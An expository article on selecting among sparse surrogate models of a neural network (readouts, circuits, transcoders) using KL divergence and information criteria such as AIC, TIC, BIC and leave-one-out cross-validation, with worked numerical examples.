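# Choosing among sparse surrogates of a neural network when all of them are wrong: what KL-based information criteria select

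## What are the candidates, and what would make one the most faithful?

A neural network turns an input into an output through millions or billions of arithmetic steps. Interpretability research tries to explain those steps in terms a person can follow. One common method is to build a surrogate, a much smaller model that stands in for the network, such as a weighted sum of a few internal units or a small piece of the network's wiring. A surrogate small enough for a person to understand will not reproduce a large network exactly, so a researcher with several surrogates has to choose among models that are all wrong.

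Akaike's information criterion (AIC), from 1973, and Takeuchi's later extension of it (TIC) estimate which of several fitted models is closest to the truth, as measured by the divergence that Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler defined in 1951. The truth is usually some process in the world that the statistician sees only through a limited sample. Here it is a neural network, which the researcher has on disk and can run on any input. Whether the criteria still choose sensibly in this case, and whether the closest surrogate is also the best explanation, depends on what the candidates are and what "faithful" means.

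### Readouts, local models and circuits

The network gives output y on input x the probability p(y|x). For a language model, x is a prompt and y is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A surrogate is a second conditional distribution, q(y|x), with a shorter description. How well it stands in for the network depends on the input distribution D, since the same surrogate can work well on arithmetic questions and be useless on French poetry.

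A sparse linear readout takes the activations of one layer (the numbers its units produce on x), multiplies a few of them by weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls a linear classifier with at most k non-zero coefficients a k-sparse probe. A layer of 4,096 units has about 11.4 billion subsets of size three, so the usual shortcut for choosing the k units is to score each one separately and keep the top k. The paper adds two methods. Adaptive thresholding trains a series of ever smaller probes, each keeping only the units with the largest weights in the previous one. Optimal sparse probing finds a subset that is provably the best, but only for small k. With either method, a new logistic regression on the chosen units sets the final weights. Choosing the units is also a form of fitting, which a count of the probe's k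 weights leaves out.

A local linear surrogate is an ordinary surrogate with a very narrow D. The researcher picks one input, generates variations on it (for instance, by deleting different words from a prompt) and fits a linear formula to the network's outputs on them. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the corresponding score as local output fidelity, which measures how well the surrogate agrees with the network within a neighbourhood of the chosen input.

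*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph. The nodes are components, such as whole layers, the attention heads that move information between positions in a text, or finer-grained features. The edges are the flow of information between them. To get outputs from a circuit, researchers run the network and ablate everything outside the circuit, replacing those activations with zeros, with their averages, or with their values on some other input. The resulting output probabilities are q(y|x). A circuit has no new weights to fit, only a choice of which parts to keep. The ablation method is also part of the surrogate, because the same subgraph can give different output distributions when run with zeros and with averages. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders,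 2024) surveys these experimental choices and concludes that the resulting scores are not robust to them.

### A probe for a label is a different thing

Many linear readouts in the literature are not candidates because they assign probabilities to human labels, while the network assigns them to tokens, so there is no distance between the two to minimise. The typical probe predicts a label such as a word's part of speech or the sentiment of a review. It is trained on annotators' labels, so its accuracy measures how much can be learned about the label from the activations. The network may never use that information. The probe may also have learned something merely correlated with the label. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

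The tuned lens is a readout trained to predict the network's own output. It applies a learned matrix and offset to the activations of a middle layer, then passes the result through the network's final output matrix. Training minimises the KL divergence (defined below) between the network's final next-token probabilities and the lens's. The tuned lens is not sparse, but a version restricted to a handful of units would be a sparse linear readout in the sense needed here.

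A surrogate can model the network well and still predict the data poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to the predictions of regression networks. Some tracked their network closely but lost the predictive gains that separated the network from simpler models. In several cases, a linear model trained directly on the data predicted the data better than the surrogate did. These results don't count against a surrogate meant to match the network, errors included, but they are a reason not to read it as an account of the task.

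### KL divergence, and why its direction matters

For a single input, the KL divergence from the network to the surrogate is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

with the sum running over possible outputs. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the output that actually occurred. KL(p‖q) is the average extra log-loss from predicting the network's outputs with q instead of with p itself. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Over a whole input distribution, KL(p‖q) means the average of this quantity for x drawn from D.

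Suppose the network answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. A cautious surrogate gives 0.6 and 0.4. Its divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats. An overconfident surrogate gives 0.999 and 0.001. Swapping p and q in the formula reverses the ranking:

| Surrogate | "yes" / "no" | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.226 | 0.311 |
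| Overconfident | 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.367 | 0.100 |

KL(p‖q) weights each output by the network's probability for it, so it is large when the surrogate gives almost no probability to an output that the network does produce. If the overconfident surrogate gave "no" a probability of exactly zero, the divergence would be infinite. KL(q‖p) weights by the surrogate's probabilities instead, so an output to which the surrogate gives almost no probability hardly counts. KL(p‖q) is usually better for an explanation, because a reader of the overconfident surrogate would never learn that the network outputs "no" one time in ten.

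There is a statistical reason for the same choice. Lecture notes from Stanford University give the identity

average of log q(y) = average of log p(y) − KL(p‖q),

where both averages run over outputs drawn from p. The term with log p(y) is the same for every surrogate. Whoever maximises the expected log-likelihood of a wrong model is therefore minimising KL(p‖q), in that direction.

Both surrogates in the table agree with the network on the most likely answer, so both would get a perfect score on a measure that checks only the top answer. Researchers often report such a measure. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports both top-token agreement and KL divergence for its replacement models, which are copies of a network with sparse approximations in place of some layers. For the smallest network, the replacement's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time. Of the two measures,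 only the KL divergence, computed from original to replacement over the 100 top-scoring tokens, depends on how the rest of the probability is distributed.

### The best member of a wrong family

A family of surrogates is the set of all surrogates that fit one description, such as all readouts from at most three units of a given layer or all circuits with at most fifty edges. The family is misspecified when no member equals the network on D. In *Model selection principles in misspecified models*, Lv and Liu (2010) call misspecification unavoidable in statistical practice. Families of surrogates are misspecified more or less by design, because an explanation that left nothing out would be the network itself.

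Even in a misspecified family, some member is closest to the network. This best-in-family member has the parameter θ* that minimises KL(p‖q) over the family. *Model Selection for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2023) calls θ* the pseudo-true value. With a finite sample, a researcher has only θ-hat, the value that best fits n queries to the network. The surrogate at θ-hat is the fitted member. In a review of the econometrician Halbert White's monograph on misspecified models, Shalizi writes that with more data the estimate should converge to the best approximation in the KL sense, whereas with a correct model it would converge to the truth. At any finite n, the fitted member is usually further from the network than the best-in-family member, and never closer.

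A simple example shows both gaps. A network sees two inputs, A and B, equally often. It answers "yes" with probability 0.45 on A and 0.55 on B. The small family ignores the input and gives a single probability of "yes". Its best member gives 0.5 and is 0.005 nats from the network. The large family has a separate probability for each input, so it contains the network and its best member is at distance zero. A researcher records ten answers, five on each input, and gets two "yes" on A and four on B. The fitted member of the small family gives 0.6, at a distance of 0.025 nats. The fitted member of the large family gives 0.4 on A and 0.8 on B, at a distance of 0.082 nats, so on this sample the large family produces the worse surrogate even though it contains the network.

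That could not have happened without the sampling error. When one family contains another, the best member of the smaller family also belongs to the larger, so the minimum distance over the larger family is the same or lower. Readouts from at most four units include all readouts from at most three, and so on up to the full layer. Circuits with at most sixty edges include all those with at most fifty, and the largest family includes the whole network, which is at distance zero.

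A particular circuit can match the network less closely after it gains a part. If two components make contributions to the output that cancel exactly, a circuit without either of them matches the network, and adding only one of the pair spoils the match. The nesting holds for families of circuits, so the best circuit of up to sixty edges is still never worse than the best of up to fifty.

So for nested families, the largest one contains the closest surrogate at the population level, meaning with D and p known exactly. The choice is less obvious when data are finite, as in the example, or when the researcher penalizes size. Families that are not nested, such as readouts from layer 5 and readouts from layer 9, can differ in their best distance from the network, so closeness can rank them even with unlimited data.

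### Two meanings of "faithful"

So far closeness has meant closeness of outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out a more general form. Its title recalls a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead fish, and the paper argues that interpretability needs similar statistical care. An explanation task, on its account, has three ingredients:

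- a distribution of queries, where a query is any well-defined question about the network, including "what would the output be if this unit had value v?";
- a set of admissible surrogates, such as subgraphs or linear maps;
- a measure of discrepancy between the network's answer to a query and the surrogate's.

The risk of a surrogate is its average discrepancy over the queries. The best surrogate has the lowest risk, and that minimum risk measures how misspecified the set is. Probing fits this form, with linear maps as surrogates and classification loss as the discrepancy. Circuit evaluation does too. Its surrogates are subgraphs, and each subgraph's output is computed with the rest of the network ablated. The discrepancy is the KL divergence between that output and the full network's.

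Once a researcher has fixed all three ingredients, the network determines which surrogate is best, or which ones tie for best. The researcher chooses the ingredients to suit a purpose, and the framework allows choosing a task that makes a favourite explanation win. According to the paper, the researcher only has to make the choice public.

When every query has the form "what does the network output on x?", with x drawn from D, the task measures output fidelity, which is the property KL(p‖q) captures. Circuit researchers often call this faithfulness, which Miller and colleagues describe as the degree to which a circuit replicates the full model's performance. Running a circuit involves ablating parts of the network, but the final score compares outputs.

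Mechanistic faithfulness is agreement between the steps that a surrogate describes and the steps that the network carries out. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, builds a case where a surrogate matches the network's outputs but not its steps. The network takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. Two units per coordinate can do this exactly, one that passes positive values and one that passes negative values with the sign flipped. Olah trained a sparse model called a transcoder to predict the layer's output from its input. On random data, the transcoder recovered almost exactly those units. He then made one input recur as 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra unit, not present in the network, that switched on for the repeated input and produced the whole memorised output.

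Low error on the training distribution does not rule this out, and the substitute mechanism may behave differently on other inputs. Olah presents the result as preliminary, and it comes from a toy model. It matters for choosing among sparse surrogates because the pressure towards simplicity produced the wrong mechanism. The memorising unit appeared only when the training objective rewarded sparse activity, since one special unit handles the repeated input with a smaller sparsity penalty than three general ones.

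Output comparisons alone cannot settle such cases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that, for transcoders in general, matching outputs is a behavioural criterion, so two mechanisms that always give the same output under test count as equally faithful. Queries about interventions can distinguish some of these mechanisms, but not always all of them.

Two models can agree more closely in their outputs than in how those outputs change when the input is edited. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) treated eleven language models as stand-ins for one another on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. They compared the models' log-odds for "yes" against "no", and how much those log-odds moved when a sentence was deleted from the prompt. The median squared correlation between two models was 0.718 for the log-odds and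 0.451 for the changes. Part of the gap comes from models agreeing on which answer is right, since it narrows when the comparison holds the correct answer fixed. These surrogates are large networks, so the figures do not carry over to sparse ones. Deleting a sentence also does not test whether the models' internal steps match.

### Two rules for choosing

The closest-surrogate rule selects the candidate with the smallest estimated KL divergence from the network. AIC and TIC estimate this divergence up to a constant shared by all candidates. Extra parameters can make a candidate seem closer to the network than it is when fit is measured on the data used for fitting, and both criteria correct for this.

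The simplest-adequate rule sets a tolerance and takes the smallest surrogate that falls within it. Much circuit research works this way. Barez and colleagues, for example, describe work that looks for minimal sets of components sufficient to reproduce a behaviour. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) give the usual argument for the rule, which is that many different models often perform almost equally well, so a researcher can pick a simple one with little loss of accuracy, and simplicity is a practical proxy for being easy to inspect.

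Suppose the best circuits with 10, 40 and 400 edges lie 0.50, 0.06 and 0.05 nats from the network. The closest-surrogate rule picks 400 edges if there are enough data to detect the 0.01 difference between the two larger circuits. The simplest-adequate rule picks 40 edges with a tolerance of 0.10, 400 with a tolerance of 0.055, and 10 with a tolerance of 0.5. The amount of data determines how the closest-surrogate rule trades size against fit, whereas the researcher has to set that trade-off for the simplest-adequate rule by choosing the tolerance. The tolerances in use are loose. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

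Counting parts does not always identify a single best candidate either. *How far can observation take us* used a network trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and small enough that every subcircuit could be listed. Several subcircuits got all four input combinations right, and some of those had the same number of edges but connected them differently.

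## Where does the dimension penalty come from, and what changes when the model is wrong?

In the example with inputs A and B, the fitted member of the large family was further from the network than the fitted member of the small one. However, the large family fits the ten recorded answers better. Their log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a surrogate gives them, is −5.87 for the large family and −6.73 for the small. AIC multiplies the log-likelihood by −2 and adds 2 for each fitted parameter. The result is 15.73 for the large family, which has two parameters, and 15.46 for the small family, which has one. AIC selects the surrogate with the lower value, which here is the one closer to the network.

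The penalty per parameter estimates the amount by which fitting has inflated the log-likelihood, though it looks like a preference for simple models.

### Scoring a surrogate on the data that shaped it

Let ℓ(θ) be the log-likelihood of the n recorded answers, and L(θ) its expected value on n new answers from the same network and input distribution. L(θ) equals a constant minus n times the KL divergence, so the fitted surrogate closest to the network is the one with the highest L(θ̂), where θ̂ denotes a surrogate's fitted parameters. Akaike's 1973 paper opens by proposing to maximise this expected log-likelihood, as de Leeuw explains in his introduction to it (*Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, 2011).

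A researcher with a limited sample can compute ℓ(θ̂) but not L(θ̂). *On Statistical Efficiency in Learning* (Ding, Diao and colleagues, 2020) points out that ℓ(θ̂) uses the sample twice, once to find θ̂ and again to estimate the expected loss at θ̂. For the small family above, ℓ(θ̂) is −6.73 and L(θ̂) is −7.14, so the optimism is 0.41 nats. For the large family, they are −5.87 and −7.70, so the optimism is 1.83 nats. These figures are for one sample, and computing them requires the network's true probabilities. The average optimism over many samples is easier to estimate, and both criteria subtract an estimate of it.

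### Two equal halves

Dixon and Ward (2018), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a form of Regularization*, set out the calculation in full. It starts by inserting the best-in-family parameter θ* between the two quantities:

ℓ(θ̂) − L(θ̂) = [ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ*)] + [ℓ(θ*) − L(θ*)] + [L(θ*) − L(θ̂)]

The term ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ*) measures how much better the fitted member does than the best-in-family member on the recorded answers. It is never negative, because θ̂ maximises ℓ. Findley (1993), in *The Overfitting Principles Supporting AIC*, calls it the overfit. The term L(θ*) − L(θ̂) measures how much worse the fitted member does than the best one on new answers, which Findley calls the loss of accuracy. It is never negative either, because θ* maximises L. The middle term is the difference between one fixed surrogate's fit to the sample and its average fit, so it averages to zero.

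Both remaining terms depend on how far θ̂ lands from θ*. Each recorded answer contributes a gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ would raise that answer's log-probability. At θ* these gradients average to zero over all possible answers, but in a finite sample they do not quite cancel. K is the variance of one answer's gradient, so the sum of n of them has variance nK. J is the average curvature of the log-loss, so ℓ bends downwards with curvature of about nJ. The top of ℓ therefore lies at a distance from θ* of about

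θ̂ − θ* ≈ (nJ)⁻¹ × (sum of the gradients at θ*),

which has variance J⁻¹KJ⁻¹/n. Statisticians call this the sandwich formula, since K sits between two copies of J⁻¹. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, is the standard reference for the behaviour of θ̂ in a wrong model. He showed that the usual significance tests become invalid there.

For the loss of accuracy, expand L to second order around θ*. The slope of L is zero there, which leaves

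L(θ*) − L(θ̂) ≈ (n/2) (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ J (θ̂ − θ*).

If a random vector u has mean zero and variance matrix V, the average of the quadratic form uᵀJu is tr(JV), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Substituting the sandwich formula V = J⁻¹KJ⁻¹ gives an average loss of accuracy of ½ tr(J · J⁻¹KJ⁻¹) = ½ tr(J⁻¹K).

For the overfit, expand ℓ around θ̂ instead. The slope of ℓ is zero at that point, and with a large sample the curvature of ℓ is close to nJ, so the same quadratic form appears and the average is again ½ tr(J⁻¹K). The two halves add up to an average optimism of tr(J⁻¹K) nats. Doubling everything and reversing the sign, as Akaike did, gives

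TIC = −2ℓ(θ̂) + 2 tr(Ĵ⁻¹K̂).

The hats mark sample estimates. Ĵ averages the second derivatives of the log-loss at θ̂, and K̂ averages the products of the gradients. Takeuchi published the criterion in Japanese in 1976, so Ding and colleagues include a derivation. They describe TIC as not widely appreciated or used compared with AIC and BIC.

With a single parameter, the trace is K/J. A larger K means noisier gradients, which push the estimate further from θ*. A larger J increases the loss from a given error in proportion to J, but it reduces the squared error in proportion to 1/J², so the penalty falls overall. With several parameters, J⁻¹K has one eigenvalue for each independent direction in parameter space, and the penalty is their sum.

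The overfit and the loss of accuracy are approximately equal in each large sample, not only on average. If the fitted member scores three nats higher than the best-in-family member on the recorded answers, its expected score on new ones will be about three nats lower. Findley notes that the middle term varies from sample to sample by an amount of order √n, which is much larger than the other two terms, so AIC estimates a model's expected log-likelihood correctly only on average over samples. Much of this noise cancels when comparing two candidates that give similar probabilities.

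### Why a correct model costs d

The probabilities that a surrogate assigns to all possible outputs sum to 1 whatever the value of θ. Differentiating that sum once shows that the gradient of log q has mean zero when the outputs really come from q. Differentiating again gives

average of (gradient × gradientᵀ) = −average of (second derivative of log q),

with both averages over outputs drawn from q. The left side has the form of K and the right side the form of J. But J and K are averages over the network's outputs, not the surrogate's. If the family is correct, the network's distribution is the surrogate's distribution at θ*, so J = K. Then J⁻¹K is the identity matrix, whose trace is the number of parameters d, and TIC becomes

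AIC = −2ℓ(θ̂) + 2d.

If the family is wrong, the identity still holds for outputs drawn from q but may fail for outputs drawn from p.

Dixon and Ward list the need for correct specification as AIC's limitation, but Akaike's original argument assumed slightly less. According to de Leeuw, Akaike considered a nested series of families, assumed that the largest contained the truth, and studied smaller ones that were "not too false", meaning that their best parameters approached the true ones at the rate 1/√n. Under that assumption, the parameter count is still the right penalty, because the difference between J and K shrinks as n grows. The assumption is useful for theory, but it does not describe a three-unit readout of a fixed network, which stays equally wrong however many answers the researcher records.

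Lv and Liu give J and K a concrete meaning for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression and therefore most sparse readouts. J comes from the variance of each answer under the best-in-family member, and K from the answers' actual variance. Lv and Liu treat the inputs as fixed, which affects the size of the penalty. Suppose a network answers "yes" with probability 0.1 on input A and 0.9 on input B, and the surrogate ignores the input. Its best member gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, so the variance of each answer under that member is 0.25. If the researcher puts A and B to the network equally often by design, the actual variance of an answer to either input is 0.09, and the penalty for the surrogate's single parameter is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. If the researcher instead draws A or B at random with equal probability, chance differences in the number of A's and B's raise the variance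 to 0.25, and the penalty is 1.

In that last case J equals K even though the surrogate is 0.37 nats from the network and badly wrong about both inputs. White built tests for misspecification from the properties of the information matrix, which J and K both equal when the model is correct. A clear difference between J and K is evidence that a model is wrong, but agreement between them does not show that it is right.

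### One parameter that costs 4, or 0.25

A researcher fits a bell curve to n measurements, estimating its mean μ and holding its variance at 1. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a measurement y is −½(y − μ)². Its gradient is y − μ and its second derivative is −1, so J = 1 and K is the true variance of the measurements. If the true variance is 4, the right penalty for the one parameter is 4 nats, four times what AIC subtracts, and if it is 0.25, the right penalty is 0.25 nats.

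The calculation in this example is exact and doesn't require a large sample. The table gives average log-likelihoods for n = 100, omitting the constant.

| True variance | K/J | Fitted mean, on the sample | Best mean | Fitted mean, on new data | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | −198 | −200 | −202 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | −49.5 | −50 | −50.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −12.375 | −12.5 | −12.625 | 0.25 |

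The two halves of the penalty are equal steps on either side of the best mean. When a family understates the noise, random scatter counts as information about the mean, so the log-likelihood rises too much as the estimate follows that scatter. If the family overstates the noise, the log-likelihood rises too little and AIC's penalty is too large.

The error in AIC's penalty can change which candidate wins. Suppose the rival is a bell curve with its mean fixed at 0 and its variance at 1, and the true mean is also 0, so estimating the mean can only do harm. When the true variance is 4, AIC prefers the estimated mean in about 48% of samples, compared with 16% under the correct penalty of 4. When the true variance is 0.25, AIC prefers it in only 0.5% of samples, again compared with 16% under the correct penalty. The excessive penalty in this second case does no harm while the true mean is 0, but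 it would also make AIC miss small departures from 0 that the data could support.

If the measurements follow a bell curve, estimating the variance as well as the mean makes the family correct. The family then has two parameters and a penalty of about 2. When the true variance is 4, this is half the smaller family's penalty, and the larger family's best member is also closer to the truth.

TIC requires an estimate of K from the data. With a true variance of 4 and 100 measurements, the estimated penalty has a standard error of about 0.57. With ten measurements, the standard error is about 1.8, nearly half of the penalty. The penalty can be harder to estimate for other model families. For a normal distribution with both mean and variance free, it is (1 + κ)/2, where κ is the average fourth power of a measurement's deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance. If the data are normal,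 κ is 3 and the penalty is 2. If they follow the more heavy-tailed Laplace distribution, κ is 6 and the penalty is 3.5, and a few extreme measurements can dominate the estimate of κ. For a readout with 100 weights, TIC requires estimating 5,050 distinct entries in each of the two matrices and then inverting one of them.

Matsuda, Uehara and Hyvärinen (2019), in *Information Criteria for Non-normalized Models*, warn that TIC is often unstable for this reason, and repeat the usual recommendation to prefer AIC unless the model is badly misspecified. That advice is sensible for a statistician who believes the chosen family is roughly right, but less reassuring for someone explaining a large network with three of its units, because such a model is likely to be badly misspecified.

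### A correction, with no preference for small models

Nothing in the derivation refers to how easily a person could understand the surrogate. The number of parameters enters because each one gives the fitting procedure another direction in which to follow sampling noise. A formula with a thousand constants, all written down before anyone recorded an answer, has no charge at all, since there is no θ̂ to wander from θ*. (Choosing among many such formulas with the same data creates optimism of its own, which this calculation leaves out.)

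The penalty also stays about the same size as the sample grows, while any real difference in fit between two families grows in proportion to n. Suppose one family has 500 more parameters than another, its best member is 0.01 nats per answer closer to the network, and both families are close enough to correct that counting parameters gives a usable penalty. Estimating the extra parameters lowers expected accuracy on n new answers by 250 nats, and the better fit raises it by 0.01n nats, so the larger family is expected to be more accurate beyond 25,000 answers. The full penalty for the extra parameters is 500 nats because it also cancels 250 nats of overfit in the observed log-likelihood. BIC's penalty grows with log n and comes from a Bayesian argument, not from this correction.

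AIC can therefore select very large models. One example in Akaike's 1973 paper reanalyses a time series for which the statistician Peter Whittle had used likelihood-ratio tests to choose a model that predicts each value from the previous 4. AIC selected a model that uses the previous 65. De Leeuw reports that Akaike took this as a warning about successive tests, but it might equally be a warning about AIC. Either way, the example offers little evidence that AIC tends to select simple models.

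Findley derives a principle of parsimony from the overfitting argument, but only for nested families whose best members are equally close to the truth. The larger family's extra parameters then only reduce accuracy, so the smaller family is the better choice, even when both are wrong. No such general rule holds for wrong families that are not nested, and Findley points to cases of "antiparsimony", in which the family with more estimated parameters has the smaller expected loss.

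A parameter count also doesn't reflect a model's structure. Ding and colleagues point out that AIC gives two neural networks the same penalty if they have the same number of neurons, however those neurons are connected. The trace can differ between them because it depends on how the outputs respond to each parameter.

### When the expansion holds

The argument requires a single best parameter θ*, in the interior of the allowed range and clearly better than any distant alternative. If a network answers "yes" with certainty on one side of a boundary and "no" on the other, and a logistic readout can reproduce that boundary, then larger weights always fit better, so no finite θ* exists and there is nothing to expand around. When the surrogate is itself a small neural network, θ* is not unique, because exchanging two hidden units leaves the outputs unchanged and gives a second optimum.

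The trace formula requires J to be invertible. If two units in a layer always have the same activation, a readout can move weight from one to the other without changing its output, so the log-loss is flat in that direction and J has no inverse. Removing one of the two units fixes this. Near-duplicates are harder to handle in practice, because J has an inverse but small errors in Ĵ produce large errors in the penalty.

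The number of parameters d must stay fixed or grow slowly as n increases. Ding and colleagues prove a version of TIC that allows larger families as data accumulate, but they limit how fast the largest dimension and the number of candidates may grow. With few data, the expansion can fail. In the example that opened this section, the large family estimates a separate probability for each input from five answers. There is a 13% chance that all five answers agree for at least one input. The fitted probability for that input is then 0 or 1, so the KL divergence from the network is infinite and a penalty of 2 cannot correct for it. Findley's proof for exponential families such as this one avoids the problem by confining the parameter to a bounded region that excludes these extremes.

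The answers must also be independent, or close to it. Findley gives a counterexample in which the model is correct but the halves do not match. The data are a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus noise, and the model estimates the single coefficient that links each value to the one before. Even with unlimited data, the loss of accuracy is 6.2 and the overfit is 1.1 on the same scale. Separate prompts drawn at random from D meet the independence requirement, but successive tokens of one long document may not.

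Finally, θ̂ must be the maximum-likelihood estimate, which excludes the many readouts trained with a penalty on large weights. Dixon and Ward describe a 1989 extension by Ritei Shibata that includes the training penalty in the calculation of both matrices. Ishiguro, Sakamoto and Kitagawa, in *Bootstrapping Log Likelihood and EIC, an Extension of AIC*, address the same restriction by estimating the optimism with bootstrapping, refitting the model to many artificial samples drawn from the recorded one.

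### Leaving out one answer at a time

Cross-validation addresses the optimism directly by scoring each answer with a surrogate fitted without it. In the leave-one-out version, a researcher removes one recorded answer, fits the surrogate to the other n − 1, and computes the log-probability that it gives to the removed answer. The score is the sum of these log-probabilities over all n answers.

Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, showed that for large n this score approaches the corrected log-likelihood. At θ̂ the gradients of all n answers sum to zero. Removing answer i, with gradient gᵢ, leaves a sum of −gᵢ, and the estimate moves by about −J⁻¹gᵢ/n to restore the balance. The log-probability of the missing answer falls by about gᵢᵀJ⁻¹gᵢ/n as a result. Added up over all the answers, these falls come to tr(J⁻¹K̂), so the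 leave-one-out score is approximately

ℓ(θ̂) − tr(J⁻¹K).

Multiplying this by −2 gives TIC. The paper's title mentions only Akaike's criterion, and Stone does not cite Takeuchi, but his general result does not assume that the model is true. He adds that assumption, which he calls the key one, to get AIC. He describes the general result as established heuristically.

In the bell-curve example, with a true variance of 4 and n = 100, the leave-one-out score averages −202.02, close to the fitted mean's true average of −202 on new data. AIC's corrected log-likelihood averages −199. Cross-validation gets the penalty right without requiring anyone to compute J or K, or to notice that the model's variance is wrong.

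Stone's paper also confirms that the correction comes from fitting. If a candidate's predictions do not depend on the recorded data, leaving out an answer does not change them, so the cross-validation score is the ordinary log-likelihood with no correction.

De Leeuw considers cross-validation by far the most natural justification for AIC. Cross-validation also works with any fitting method, including penalised ones. It requires n separate fits, where TIC needs one fit and two matrices, but this is seldom a serious obstacle for a logistic regression on a few units, and the refits avoid inverting a poorly estimated J. However, the equivalence applies to leaving out one answer at a time. Ding and colleagues note that the more common practice of holding out a tenth or a third of the data behaves differently even in large samples.

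## Which candidate do AIC, TIC and BIC select when none is true?

AIC and TIC correct for the average optimism, but the corrected scores still vary from sample to sample, so the closest candidate does not always get the best score. Hsu, Ing and Tong (2019), in *On model selection from a finite family*, see a serious gap in the literature on the basic problem of using n observations to choose among k models, none necessarily true. Existing theorems describe what a criterion selects as n grows. The selection depends on how fast the penalty grows compared with the difference between two families' log-likelihoods.

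### How far apart the log-likelihoods get

Let q₁ and q₂ be the best members of two families. The difference between the maximised log-likelihoods is

ℓ₁(θ̂₁) − ℓ₂(θ̂₂) = (overfit of family 1) − (overfit of family 2) + Σ log [q₁(yᵢ|xᵢ) / q₂(yᵢ|xᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the n recorded answers. Each overfit averages half of that family's trace, tr(J⁻¹K), and does not grow with n. Each term of the sum has an average δ, the number of nats by which q₁ is closer to the network than q₂, and a standard deviation s. The sum is therefore about nδ, give or take s√n. Findley (1991), in *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC*, sets out the possible cases for regression models, and the same reasoning applies to surrogates.

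| The two best members | Size of the difference | AIC | BIC | Penalty growing faster than √n, slower than n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is closer to the network | Proportional to n | Selects the closer family | Selects the closer family | Selects the closer family |
| Equally close, same distribution | Bounded | Can keep selecting the larger family | Selects the smaller family | Selects the smaller family |
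| Equally close, different distributions | Proportional to √n | Selects each about half the time | Selects each about half the time | Selects the smaller family |

The table applies to large samples. For each parameter, AIC subtracts 1 nat from the log-likelihood, while BIC subtracts ½ log n, which is 4.6 nats at 10,000 answers and 6.9 at a million.

### When one family is closer

A lead that grows in proportion to n eventually exceeds any penalty that grows more slowly than n. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models*, prove this for mixtures, which describe a population as a blend of k simpler distributions, such as bell curves, where k is the order of the mixture. Their Proposition 13 shows that when the truth is not a mixture of the assumed kind, any criterion whose penalty per observation shrinks to zero, including AIC and BIC,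 eventually selects an order whose best mixture is as close to the truth as that of any candidate order. Unlike the derivation of TIC, the proof does not require a unique best parameter or a differentiable likelihood.

The proposition does not establish that the selected order is the smallest of those that tie. Mixtures are nested, so if each added component brings the best mixture slightly closer to the true distribution, AIC and BIC both eventually select the largest order on the researcher's list. Likewise, with sparse readouts, if every unit in a layer helps a little, AIC, TIC and BIC all select the readout from the full layer once there are enough answers.

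The number of answers needed differs greatly between criteria. In the earlier example of a family with 500 extra parameters and a lead of 0.01 nats, AIC's average score starts to favour the larger family at 25,000 answers, the point where that family becomes the more accurate one. BIC's average score does so at about 290,000. A penalty of √(n log n) nats per parameter also grows more slowly than n, but it favours the smaller family until about 62 billion answers.

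### Ties between nested families

Suppose a fourth unit adds nothing to a readout from three. The best four-unit readout gives it a weight of zero, so the two families share a best member and every term of the sum is zero. The larger family then fits better only through overfitting, and this advantage does not grow with the sample size. AIC's penalty for the extra unit is also constant, so its probability of selecting the larger family settles at a fixed positive value. BIC's penalty keeps growing, so its probability of selecting the larger family falls to zero.

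Nishii (1988) showed in *Maximum likelihood principle and model selection when the true model is unspecified* that BIC is strongly consistent and AIC is inconsistent, even when the true distribution lies outside the assumed family. As the data accumulate, a consistent criterion's probability of selecting the smallest of the families closest to the true distribution approaches 1, and a strongly consistent criterion makes only finitely many wrong selections.

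The bell curve from the previous section shows how slow this can be. The assumed variance is 1, but the true variance is 4. The true mean is 0, so estimating it is unnecessary. The table gives the share of samples in which each criterion selects the candidate that estimates the mean.

| Criterion | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| TIC, with the true K/J | 16% | 16% | 16% |
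| BIC | 28% | 13% | 6% |

BIC does worse than TIC here until n is about 3,000, because it also counts parameters regardless of how noisy each one is. None of these errors reduces accuracy much. With 10,000 answers, always estimating the unneeded mean adds 0.0002 nats of divergence on average. Such an error may matter more in an explanation, where a reader would take the extra unit for part of the network's method.

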